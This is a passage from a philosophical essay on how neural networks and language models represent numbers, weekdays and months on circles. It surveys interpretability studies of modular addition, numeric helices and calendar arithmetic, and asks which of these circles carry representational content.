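At frequency 3 modulo 7, each number sits three-sevenths of a turn past the previous one, so the order around the circle is 0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2, and no two neighbours are consecutive numbers. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the neighbours of 0 are 8 and 105 at frequency 14, but 50 and 63 at frequency 52. If closeness on a circle represented closeness between numbers, these two circles would be inconsistent about which numbers are closest to 0.

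Addition is a rotation on all the circles. Adding 4, for example, turns every point on a given circle through the same angle. Let *V* hold among three points when the angles of the first two add up to the angle of the third. Then *V* holds among the points for *a*, *b* and *c* if and only if *a* + *b* leaves the same remainder as *c*. This is a structural correspondence in the strict two-way sense, but for a relation among three things instead of two.

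*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) provides good evidence that the match is to the operation. Nguyen trained the same kind of network to multiply the numbers 1 to 112 modulo 113. Its embedding showed no pattern in numerical order, so Nguyen reordered the numbers by their discrete logarithms. A number's discrete logarithm is the exponent needed to get it from a fixed base, here 3, so multiplying two numbers adds their logarithms. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. In the new order, four frequencies stood out, and 496 of the 512 neurons followed mainly one frequency each, whereas none had in numerical order. About 80% of the networks trained from different random starts learned this method.

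Addition still does not determine which point goes with which number. A relabelling *f* preserves addition if *f*(*a* + *b*) = *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*), with sums taken modulo the same number. Every number is a sum of 1s, so if *f*(1) = *m*, then *f*(*n*) = *mn*. When the modulus is prime, every *m* except 0 gives each number a different label. There are therefore six such relabellings for modulus 7 and 112 for modulus 113, including the one that changes nothing. For example, multiplying by 3 modulo 7 turns 5 + 4 = 2 into 1 + 5 = 6, which is also true.

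The symmetries of addition mod 7 are mostly different from the rotations and reflections of the weekday loop. Moving every number on by one would turn 5 + 4 = 2 into 6 + 5 = 3, which is false. Only 0 leaves other numbers unchanged when added to them, so a rotation or reflection that moves 0 can't preserve addition. Only two of the loop's 14 symmetries preserve it: the one that moves nothing and the reflection that swaps each *n* with −*n*.

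The tokens have to determine which point represents which number. The embedding maps each input token to a point, and the output weights map each point to an output token. Once any number except 0 is assigned a point, addition determines the points for all the others. The frequencies can't fix this assignment, because relabelling the numbers only changes a circle's frequency, and the frequencies vary from one training run to the next.

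### The pizza algorithm

The clock algorithm multiplies a value that depends on *a* by a value that depends on *b*. Attention can do this, because it multiplies the information it moves by weights that themselves depend on the input. Zhong, Liu and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59 and, in some of them, fixed the attention weights so that they no longer depended on the input. These networks still learned the task, and many still had circular embeddings. Zhong and colleagues concluded that they used a different method, which works inside the circle:

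1. The network averages the points for *a* and *b*. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre at angle *w*(*a* + *b*)/2, and its distance from the centre is |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|.
2. Every pair with the same sum has its midpoint on the same line, though perhaps on opposite sides of the centre. Doubling the angle brings the two sides together at *w*(*a* + *b*). The neurons can do this without multiplying, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is approximately cos 2*t*, and absolute values are easy for them to compute.
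3. The output weights then score each candidate, as in the clock algorithm. The score is |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*).

The midpoints closest to a given line fill two thin slices on opposite sides of the centre, hence the name.

The extra factor in the score is a weakness. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both midpoints fall at the centre, so they don't distinguish the sums, 8 and 10. A prime modulus has no exact opposites, but some pairs come close. Modulo 7, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 give 2, but at frequency 1 the factor is 0.90 for the first pair and only 0.22 for the second. Adding a second circle at frequency 3 helps, because its factors for the same pairs are 0.22 and 0.62.

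Researchers can also use the factor to tell the algorithms apart. Zhong and colleagues took a network with fixed attention and reduced it to a single circle. The pizza formula then accounted for 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75%. The score for the right answer also depended on *a* − *b*, which it would not do under the clock algorithm. As they let attention depend more on the input, networks switched quite sharply from pizza to clock.

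Many of their networks fitted neither description. By a strict standard, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular embeddings, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Other embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves.

### One algorithm behind both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, that the clock and the pizza are versions of one method. They examined networks of both kinds, as well as simpler ones without attention. To compare neurons on different circles, they relabelled the inputs, multiplying them by a suitable number so that any frequency looks like frequency 1. In the first layer, the total input to nearly every neuron was the sum of two waves, cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + φ′), where φ and φ′ are the neuron's phases.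 Replacing neurons with fitted waves usually left accuracy intact, though the later layers of transformers also needed waves in *a* + *b*.

A neuron of this type is active only when the answer is in a certain group of numbers that are neighbours on the neuron's circle. Neurons of other frequencies respond to other groups, and the right answer is the number that the groups share. McCracken and colleagues call this an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, and it resembles the way grid-cell modules with different spacings could identify one place. They prove that the number of frequencies a network needs to separate the right answer clearly from the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed that pattern.

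He and colleagues' results help to explain how neurons that only add waves can produce the clock's products. Suppose a neuron's phases are equal and it squares its input. The square of cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + φ) contains the term cos(*w*(*a* + *b*) + 2φ), which depends on the sum of the numbers. He and colleagues found that the neuron's output weights follow a wave with the phase doubled, cos(*wc* + 2φ), which picks out this term. They also found that the phases of neurons with the same frequency are spread evenly, so most of the unwanted terms cancel. If one averages over all phases, what remains is

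cos²(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) · cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*).

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor like the pizza's. For neurons that pass on positive inputs and block negative ones, which most real networks use, the same averaging gives exactly the pizza's score, up to a constant. The same neurons can therefore produce both the clock's formula for the sum and the pizza's dependence on the difference.

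In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) prove that if the two phases of each neuron are equal, the inputs to the first-layer neurons of one frequency form a disc, which is the pizza algorithm's set of midpoints at twice the size. If the phases are independent, the inputs form a torus, with one circle for *a* and another for *b*. The disc is a projection of the torus. Neither shape is the circle of sums that the clock algorithm requires at this stage.

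Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then analysed hundreds of trained networks, including the clock and pizza examples that Zhong and colleagues published. Both examples contained the disc, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in each. Counting the holes in the shapes gave similar results for both designs, with discs in the first layer and discs or circles later on. Only networks that received the two embeddings side by side, rather than added or mixed by attention, formed a torus. Moisescu-Pareja's team concludes that the pure clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

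This is strong evidence that the two designs share a first stage, but they are not identical. One of Zhong and colleagues' measures, which tests whether small changes in *a* and *b* affect the scores in the same way, still separates the designs quite well in the new data. Some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also carry the clock's term in *a* + *b* from the start. Part of the disagreement may arise because Nanda and colleagues mostly described neurons' outputs, where products have already appeared, while the later papers describe their inputs.

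### Does the algorithm affect the content?

If content depends on how a system uses a structure, a change of algorithm could change what the circle represents. Switching between the clock and pizza algorithms seems to make little difference. Both use the angles of the input points, both succeed because those angles add up as the numbers do, and both would improve if the angles matched addition more closely. The point for 5 therefore has the same content under either algorithm, as does the point for 4.

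The midpoint carries information that the clock's result lacks. Its direction depends on *a* + *b*, and its distance from the centre depends on *a* − *b*. Later processing is sensitive to this distance, which affects how much higher the right answer scores than the others. But the task doesn't require *a* − *b*, and sensitivity to it causes mistakes. On Shea's account, the distance therefore carries information about *a* − *b* without representing it.

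A table of memorised answers would make a much larger difference. Nanda and colleagues found that their network first memorised its training pairs, then gradually built the circles between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, before its accuracy on new pairs rose. During that period, its answers to the training pairs depended increasingly on the five frequencies. If the circles get their content from how the network uses them, they probably acquired it gradually, some time before any test of accuracy could reveal it.

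The finished network does very well on the checklist for use. We know that the relation that matters is the addition of angles, and we know which neurons and output weights respond to it. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse, while removing others did no harm. When Zhong and colleagues cut the embedding of a clock network down to three circles, the network still answered every question correctly. The method also works for the 70% of pairs left out of training, which a table of separate answers would not explain.

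An experiment by Nanda and colleagues tests what Williams calls success relevance, which is whether a closer match brings more success. They removed all of the neurons' activity except the parts that exactly follow the cosine and sine of *w*(*a* + *b*). The network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, fell by 77%.

These networks also contain circles that they barely use. The embedding in Nanda and colleagues' network has a sixth frequency that later stages mostly don't use. In a pizza network, Zhong and colleagues found three extra circles suited to the input pairs on which the main three work badly. The network was 99.7% accurate with only the main circles and 16.7% accurate with only the extra ones. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the extra circles helped early in training and then fell out of use. If so, a network can keep a circle after it stops using it in the way that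 explains why the circle is there.

### Numbers, remainders or tokens

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes this algorithm as representing numbers as rotations. That description is too strong if "numbers" means things with sizes. The network doesn't use the fact that 6 is greater than 5, its circles don't preserve numerical order, and adding 113 to 5 gives 5 again. The circles more plausibly represent remainders after division by 113, which have exactly the structure that the circles mirror and the network uses.

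But the network may represent only its own tokens. Power and colleagues point out that its inputs are abstract symbols with no internal structure, and *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025) makes a similar point about the vectors that replace them. The network learns only from a table of which token follows which pair. Power and colleagues add that multiplying the numbers 1 to 112 modulo 113 gives the same table as adding modulo 112, with the tokens renamed. Training on either operation could therefore produce exactly the same weights, and nothing inside the network could determine whether it represents products or sums.

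In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) used pictures of the letters A to W instead of numerals to stand for the remainders modulo 23. They trained an image generator, given two letters, to draw the letter for their sum. The generator developed circular representations and combined them using the same trigonometric identities. One could describe it as adding remainders written as letters or as having learned an unusual rule about letters.

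The defender of remainders can reply that addition explains why the table has the pattern it does. The experimenters intended the network to add and calculated every training answer by adding. On Shea's account, both a designer's intention and learning from feedback can give a system its task, and here they could give the network different tasks. Suppose the experimenters had misprinted one training answer, so that 20 + 30 was 51, and the finished network answered 50. That answer would be right if the network's task were to add remainders, but wrong if its task were to reproduce the table. With no misprints, the two tasks have the same correct answers, so we can't tell from the network's successes and failures which task it has.

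A point's position encodes how its token combines with every other token, so the claim that each point represents only its own token is also incomplete. If the network needed only to tell tokens apart, any arrangement of 113 distinct points would do. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained transformers on equations in which the tokens changed meaning from one sequence to the next. The networks learned to solve them almost perfectly, but instead of circles they used strategies such as copying earlier answers, recognising the element that leaves others unchanged, and ruling out impossible answers. This suggests that circles form when each token has a lasting role for the embedding to store.

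The most defensible view is therefore that a point represents the role its token plays in addition. If a remainder is just a position in such a structure, as some philosophers of mathematics hold about numbers in general, then representing the role is close to representing the remainder. But nothing in the network itself determines which token is 1, because addition modulo 7 doesn't distinguish 1 from 3. Only the experimenters' convention makes the token "1" stand for one. The network can thus represent the structure of the remainders determinately, but its points stand for particular remainders only through their tokens.

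Large language models learn number words from text in which people also use them to count, measure and date things. A circle of numbers in such a model could therefore represent more than a circle in a small network, where a token's only role is its place in one table.

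## Number helices and calendar arithmetic in language models

Language models trained on ordinary text also represent numbers on circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums *a* + *b* with both numbers between 0 and 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of these sums right, respectively.

In GPT-J, the activations for these numbers drift in one direction as the numbers grow, and they also repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark put both patterns into one formula:

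helix(*a*) = *a* **l** + Σ<sub>*T*</sub> [cos(2π*a*/*T*) **c**<sub>*T*</sub> + sin(2π*a*/*T*) **s**<sub>*T*</sub>], with *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

**l**, **c**<sub>*T*</sub> and **s**<sub>*T*</sub> are directions in activation space, which they found by fitting the formula to the activations. With one period, the formula describes an ordinary helix, which goes round a circle while it rises steadily. With four periods, a point goes round four circles at once as it rises. They included the period of 100 partly because it was prominent in the data and because people write numbers in base 10.

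A number's position on each circle depends only on its remainder after division by the period. For example, 17 is odd, so it shares a point with all other odd numbers on the circle of period 2. Its remainders on the circles of period 5, 10 and 100 are 2, 7 and 17. The circle of period 100 is enough to distinguish the numbers from 0 to 99, but consecutive numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, compared with 36 degrees on the circle of period 10. As in the small networks, the extra circles add precision, whereas the grid-cell modules in the corridor extended the range.

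To test how well a straight line would work for storing numbers, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted one to GPT-J's activations and added numbers by adding their positions along it. The fit was very close (*R*² = 0.997), but this method got fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 right, while GPT-J itself got over 80%. With a hundred numbers on one line, even a small error in position can give the wrong sum.

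### Testing the helix

A nine-term formula might describe the activations well without capturing anything the model uses. To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with a different first number, replaced the activation for that number with the helix formula's value for *a*, and measured how much the score for the answer *a* + *b* rose. For comparison, they repeated the test with the real activation for *a*, its first nine principal components, and a nine-term polynomial. The table gives the average rise at the layer where it was largest, for addition and five other tasks.

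| Task | Real activation | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| *a* divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of *a* divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the real activation. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers also worked on the other 20%, while one fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not work. This is good evidence that GPT-J uses the helix to add. The principal components did better in three of the other tasks, so GPT-J's number activations probably contain structure that the helix leaves out.

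Kantamneni and Tegmark then looked at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for *a* and *b* to this token. The feed-forward modules, which transform the information at each token separately, build a helix for *a* + *b* in layers 14 to 18, and later feed-forward modules turn that helix into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the clock algorithm from the small networks. This conclusion goes beyond their evidence, because they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, and other methods could also produce a helix for the sum. The helix for the sum also fitted less well in Llama-3.1-8B, which may use additional methods.

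### Digit circles and heuristics

Levy and Geva (2024) began *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* with the mistakes that models make in arithmetic. When a model gets 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833 wrong, it is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834, which suggests that models handle digits separately. Levy and Geva trained a circular probe for each digit and tested the probes on new numbers. The probes recovered every digit correctly for 91% of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A single circular probe for the whole number succeeded less than 1% of the time.

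Their circle for units is the same as the helix's circle of period 10, but their circle for tens differs from the circle of period 100. For example, 70 and 79 share a point on the tens circle but are about 32 degrees apart on the circle of period 100.

Levy and Geva also moved a number to the opposite side of one digit's circle, which should change that digit by five and turn 375 into 325, for example. When they did this in prompts such as "375 + 0 =", Llama 3 8B gave exactly the predicted number 10% to 15% of the time, and a number close to it about half the time. A random replacement would succeed 0.1% of the time, so the digit circles have some effect. But the change often failed, so the model may also represent the same number in other ways, as Levy and Geva acknowledge.

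*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) defends a rival view, that models add using many neurons that each apply a rough rule. One such neuron mainly raises the scores of "5", "05" and "005". The two views are partly different descriptions of the same thing. For example, a neuron that favours even answers can be described as applying a rough rule or, together with a neuron that favours odd answers, as part of a circle of period 2. The views differ on whether the rules fit together into a system. Finding circles does not settle this, because models with similar representations of numbers can still differ in the functional structure they have learned, as *Convergent Evolution* (2026) argues.

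### Interventions on the weekday and month circles

Calendar questions are also addition problems. Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", covering every starting point and intervals of up to a full cycle. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has circles for days and months but correctly answered only 8 and 10, so having the circles is not enough to answer the questions.

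To test whether the two larger models use their circles, the researchers moved the activation for the month in the question to another month's place on the circle. They replaced the rest of that activation with its average over all the prompts, to remove any other trace of the original month from it. In early layers, this changed the answers' scores almost as much as replacing the entire activation with the other month's. The same held for days of the week. In Mistral 7B, they also moved the activation to positions inside and outside the weekday circle, and found that the answer depended on the angle.

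The experiments by Engels and colleagues support the claim that later layers can read the month or day from its position on the circle. This is weaker than their conclusion that the circles are "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. The experiments don't show that the model adds by moving round the circle, because a set of separate detectors would respond the same way. The interventions stopped working at around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day or month to the final token, so the addition probably happens at that token.

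An earlier paper, *Successor Heads* (2023), had already hinted at a role for numbers. It describes attention heads that turn an item in a sequence into the next one, and finds that they respond to a feature that "February" shares with "2", "32" and "twelve". The positions of all four items in their sequences end in the digit 2, so a feature that groups them has a period of ten, not twelve.

### How Llama works out six months after August

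Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced the whole addition step in Llama-3.1-8B. They report that the model answers "What month is six months after August?" by turning August into 8, adding 6 to get 14, and turning 14 into February. It uses the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and plain sums.

They first located the addition. For each quantity, such as the starting month, they searched for a small subspace that carries it, by training a set of directions *R* so that the following replacement changes the answer in the right way:

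*h*′ = *h* + *RR*ᵀ(*h*<sub>c</sub> − *h*).

Here *h* is the activation in one run and *h*<sub>c</sub> is the activation in another. The formula replaces the part of *h* that lies in the subspace with the same part of *h*<sub>c</sub> and keeps the rest of *h*. For example, copying the starting month from a question about October into "two months after April" should produce December.

Copying the starting point or the interval at the final token, just before layer 18's feed-forward module, produced the predicted answer in 93% to 99% of test pairs for months, weekdays and hours. Just after that module, copying the starting month worked far less often, and copying the result began to work. The result of a plain sum also appeared at that point, so layer 18 seems to combine the inputs in all four tasks.

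Feucht and colleagues also copied states between different kinds of question, for which they had not trained the subspaces. This makes the results more convincing, because a search for subspaces can find what researchers train it to find. Copying the state for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made Llama answer "February", and across month questions the model gave the predicted answer about as often as it gives the right answer in a normal run. Copying the state for "six months after August" into a plain sum made the model answer "14". Transfers in this direction gave the predicted sum over 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never produced a month.

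The answers that were 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14, would make sense if the model computes the sum on circles. The periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 all divide 100, so 14 and 114 fall at the same point on each circle. Calendar questions rarely involve large numbers, and the model may not represent the hundreds when it answers them.

The researchers looked for the circles directly by training probes on plain sums and applying them to calendar questions, where they found the same circles. In *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, works through 6 + 8 on three of them. On the circle of period 2, 6 and 8 are both at 0, and so is their sum. On the circle of period 5, they are at 1 and 3, and their sum is at 4. On the circle of period 10, they are at 6 and 8, and their sum, 14, is at 4.

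These three circles determine only the last digit of a sum. The sums 4, 14 and 24 therefore have the same positions on all three, although they correspond to April, February and December. The circle of period 20 separates 14 from 4, and the circle of period 50 also separates 24 from 4. Feucht and colleagues used all five circles to steer month questions, but only the three smallest for weekday questions. Those three can't distinguish 6 from 16, although these sums correspond to different days.

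### The neurons that add

In layer 18's feed-forward module, 28 neurons (0.2% of the total) perform most of this computation. The researchers chose them because their outputs lie mainly in the subspace for the sum. Of these neurons, 16 also matter for months and 15 for weekdays. The table gives the model's accuracy for calendar intervals of up to one cycle when the researchers silenced either these neurons or all the others in the module.

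| Task | Normal | Without the 28 | With only the 28 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sums | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

The neurons fall into groups, one for each period. Within a group, each neuron pushes the activation in its own direction on the circle, and the sum of these pushes points to the correct remainder. The rough rules described in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* therefore do work together here. For instance, two neurons distinguish odd sums from even ones. Silencing only these two made the model give more probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

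This also fills part of the gap that Kantamneni and Tegmark left. Each neuron in Llama's feed-forward modules multiplies two weighted sums of its input. In calendar tasks, for 17 of the 28 neurons, one sum depends mainly on the starting point and the other mainly on the interval, so these neurons can form the kind of product the clock algorithm needs. In plain addition, however, both factors depend on both numbers, so the method may not be exactly the same.

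### Where the account is incomplete

Feucht and colleagues could steer the model by setting the circles to a new sum. For "four months after March", changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. This worked well on average across many prompts, but only when they made the circles ten times their normal size. Even then, it largely failed for some prompts, including "three months after January". Later layers must therefore also use other information, which is why Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete".

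Llama's accuracy on month questions with the 28 neurons silenced suggests the same thing. It is still 37%, over four times the chance rate. Other neurons may do some of the addition, or the model may have memorised common cases.

The results for weekdays are less orderly than those for months, perhaps because weekdays have no standard numbering. Transfers between weekday questions and plain sums made sense only if Monday counted as 5, but steering worked best when Saturday counted as 0 and Monday as 2. The researchers, who call this "messy", are confident that the model uses the addition neurons for weekdays but do not claim to know how it numbers them.

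On month questions with intervals of up to 24 months, Llama was right every time the month's number plus the interval came to 12 or less, but only 55% of the time when the sum was larger. This suggests that Llama doesn't answer by moving round the month circle, since crossing from December to January would then be no harder than any other step. Many of the mistakes arose after the addition. When the researchers copied the states from wrongly answered month questions into plain sums, 63% of the transfers still produced the correct sum.

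They also searched for circles at the final token and found no reliable circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after layer 18 had combined the inputs. This supports their account but would be weak evidence alone, because they searched only the five leading principal components and could have missed a circle that accounts for less of the variance. The transfers and the errors at the turn of the year are stronger evidence. All of this evidence comes from one model and one kind of question.

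### A resemblance that the task does not use

At the token for August, Llama has a circle on which the months are in calendar order, but it does the arithmetic with its number circles. Nothing in the mechanism that Feucht and colleagues describe responds to August's point being close to September's on the month circle. A theory that assigned content by resemblance alone would still pick out the month circle as the representation of the year. It would probably pass over the number circles, since on the circle of period 5, for example, January, June and November share a point.

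The number circles meet Shea's conditions about as well as anything yet found in a large language model. We know that their angles add as numbers do, we know many of the neurons involved, and silencing those neurons causes mistakes. By the same standard, we have no good reason to say that closeness on the month circle represents closeness in the year when the model does this task.

The points on the month circle can still represent months. The word "August" produces one of these points, and the interventions by Engels and colleagues suggest that later layers use its position to identify the month. Twelve separate labels would then fully describe what the circle contributes to the sum, even though they leave out the order of the months.

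The case is therefore an objection to basing content on resemblance without use, but not to basing it on exploited structural correspondence. On the latter account, the number circles have the content instead. The case also shows that someone who looks only at shapes could easily choose the wrong vehicle.

The state for 14 could represent the number or the fourteenth month counted from January. In a calendar question, both interpretations would make the state accurate in the same situations, as with the places and remainders that a grid-cell module might represent. The number seems the better candidate, because the model also uses the same neurons to add hours and plain numbers, and only the number explains their success in all of these tasks.

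### Is conversion a use of the circle?

A defender of the month circle can reply that Llama must convert August's point to the number 8, and that this conversion uses the circle. How the conversion works determines whether it uses the relations between the points.

A model can't compute a month's position on the circle of period 2 as a weighted sum of the month's two coordinates on a flat month circle. If *m* is the month's number, any such sum has the form *A* cos(2π*m*/12 + φ), which rises and falls once a year, while the position on the circle of period 2 switches every month. The model must therefore either use other parts of the month's activation or process the month circle non-linearly. When Engels and colleagues averaged out the other parts in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the answers still followed the month circle, so at least those models can probably process it non-linearly.

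A non-linear conversion might consist of twelve detectors, one for each month, which would work with any arrangement of distinct points. Alternatively, the conversion might measure how far round the circle each month is from January. Then the same step round the circle would always add one to the number, and the order of the points would meet Shea's condition. Researchers could test for this second kind of conversion by fitting it to a few months and trying it on the rest.

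Even this rule would use only the linear order of the months from January to December. It would not use the closeness of December to January, which makes the order circular. The model's difficulty with calculations that cross from December into January fits a linear order better than a circular one.

The model is more likely to use the circle when it converts 14 back to February. On a circle with twelve positions, 2 and 14 are the same point, so placing the sum there would subtract the 12 automatically. But if the model did this accurately, it should not make so many more mistakes when the sum exceeds 12. Feucht and colleagues did not analyse this step, so it is unclear whether the model uses the late circle to work out the month or only to store the result.

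### Do other tasks use the circle?

Llama might use its month circle for questions that nobody has examined in this way, such as counting backwards ("four months before July") or finding the interval between two months, which Feucht and colleagues mention. The circle could also help predict things that vary gradually over the year, such as the weather, because a model that treats nearby points alike would make similar predictions for July and August. But on Shea's account, the order of the months on the circle could be useful without representing anything, as with the order among the honeybee's dances.

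One negative result can't show that a structure has no use, so a use remains possible. But someone who claims that the circle represents the year still needs to name a task and find a process that responds to the relations between the circle's points.

The best candidate so far is the circle of answers in late layers. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Llama-3.1-8B gave most of the probability to the right day and much of the rest to its neighbours. Distances along the curve of answers at layer 28 correlated with distances between the model's probability distributions over answers, at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. When the researchers moved the activation along the curve, the model's most probable answer passed through the days in order.

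This relation affects the output, and it might help the model succeed. People who get the day wrong usually name one next to it, so a model that predicts human text would predict better if it gave the neighbouring days some probability. However, layer 28 is close to the end of the network, and Gupta and colleagues expect layers this late to represent the model's upcoming output rather than the day itself. Closeness on the late circle may then reflect how easily one weekday name could replace another in a text, which can differ from closeness in the week.

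## Whether the circle stands for the week or for words about the week

The doubt about the late circle applies to every calendar circle in a language model. People mention January together with February more often than with August, so month names have a cyclic order in text. A circle could match that pattern of word use, and match the calendar only because the text does. On this word-statistics reading, the circle represents only facts about words.

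### How word counts produce a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show that word counts are enough to produce the shape. They study word embedding models such as word2vec, which are much simpler than language models. These give each word one fixed vector and learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. The derivation runs as follows:

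1. Let *P*<sub>*ij*</sub> be how often words *i* and *j* occur close together, and *P*<sub>*i*</sub> how often *i* occurs at all. Each pair gets a score, (*P*<sub>*ij*</sub> − *P*<sub>*i*</sub>*P*<sub>*j*</sub>) / ½(*P*<sub>*ij*</sub> + *P*<sub>*i*</sub>*P*<sub>*j*</sub>), which is positive if the words occur together more often than chance.
2. Training adjusts the vectors until the dot product of any two is as close as possible to the pair's score. The best solution uses the strongest patterns in the table of scores (its leading eigenvectors) as coordinates.
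3. Suppose the score for two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January and February score the same as November and December. Moving every month on by one then leaves the table unchanged.
4. The patterns in such a table are waves, because a shifted cosine wave is just a mixture of a cosine and a sine of the same frequency. They come in pairs of equal strength, cos(2π*km*/12) and sin(2π*km*/12), where *m* is the month and *k* the number of cycles per year.
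5. Each pair puts the months on a circle. If scores fall smoothly as the interval grows, the wave with one cycle per year is the strongest, and the largest circle has the months in calendar order.

The same steps work for the week. Suppose a day scores 1 with itself, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 with days one, two and three steps away (these numbers are made up). The strength of the wave with *k* cycles per week is 1 + 1.2 cos(2π*k*/7) + 0.6 cos(4π*k*/7) + 0.4 cos(6π*k*/7), which gives 1.25, 0.44 and 0.20 for *k* = 1, 2 and 3. The radii are proportional to the square roots, 1.12, 0.66 and 0.45. The days are in order on the largest circle, but on the second largest, Monday sits between Thursday and Friday.

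The weaker waves bend the loop out of its plane, which is why three-dimensional plots of the months look like a saddle. Years don't repeat in a cycle, so the theory predicts an open, rippled curve for them. Karkada and colleagues found both shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google.

Real text only roughly meets the assumption in step 3. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026, *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*) found that, in a sample of 17 million words from Wikipedia, the interval between two months accounted for 87% of the variation in their scores. They also extend the theory to other symmetries. For example, they derive the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement of chords in music theory, from the order of chords in 371 Bach chorales. The mathematics is therefore the same whether or not the symbols in a sequence describe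 anything outside it.

### Circles that save space

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found a month circle in a network trained on a different task. The network received a list of which of 10,000 common words occurred in a stretch of Wikipedia. It was trained to compress this list into far fewer numbers, such as 1,000, and then recover it.

With so little room, the directions for different words have to overlap, so each word that is present disturbs the readings for others. Prieto and colleagues show that this interference, which researchers usually treat as noise, can help when words tend to occur together. For example, "December" raises the reading for "Christmas", which is probably in the passage too. The network therefore gave such words similar directions, and the months formed a circle. When the researchers gave the network more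 room, the directions for the months moved to right angles to one another and the circle disappeared.

The months in this network are what Prieto and colleagues call presence-coding features. Each one marks whether something is there, and their arrangement depends on correlations and lack of space. A value-coding feature makes a quantity, such as an angle or a coordinate, available to a linear probe. Prieto and colleagues trained a second network to give the direction from one American city to another. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so there were no correlations to learn from, but the network still laid the cities out as a map, because subtracting coordinates solves the task. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept the coordinates and blanked out the rest of the embedding, and to 22% without the coordinates. The circles in networks that learn modular addition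 are also value-coding features.

By this test, the number circles that Llama uses for addition look like value-coding, and its month circle looks more like presence-coding. But a circle that first arises from correlations could become useful later. Prieto and colleagues leave open how to tell the two apart in large models.

### The season behind the words

Karkada and colleagues have good evidence that, at least in word embeddings, the circle of months does not simply reflect how often month names occur together, which is the crudest explanation based on word statistics. They describe their test as removing every sentence in which two months occur together, but they actually set the co-occurrence score for every pair of months to zero, the value for words that occur together only as often as chance predicts. They then computed vectors of 1,000 coordinates for 25,000 words. The months still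 formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products of their vectors came close to the original scores.

The information survived in the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Karkada and colleagues explain this with a hidden variable *t*, the time of year, which makes each word more or less likely:

*P*(*i* | *t*) = *P*(*i*) [1 + *g*(*t* − *t*<sub>*i*</sub>)].

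Here *t*<sub>*i*</sub> is the word's season, and *g* is highest at zero and decreases on both sides. If the season alone links the words, averaging over the year gives a co-occurrence that depends only on how far apart their seasons are. Every seasonal word then strengthens the same waves, whereas the deletion affects only 144 entries. In a small table of just the months and ten seasonal words, the months still came out in order, but they did not when the words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words.

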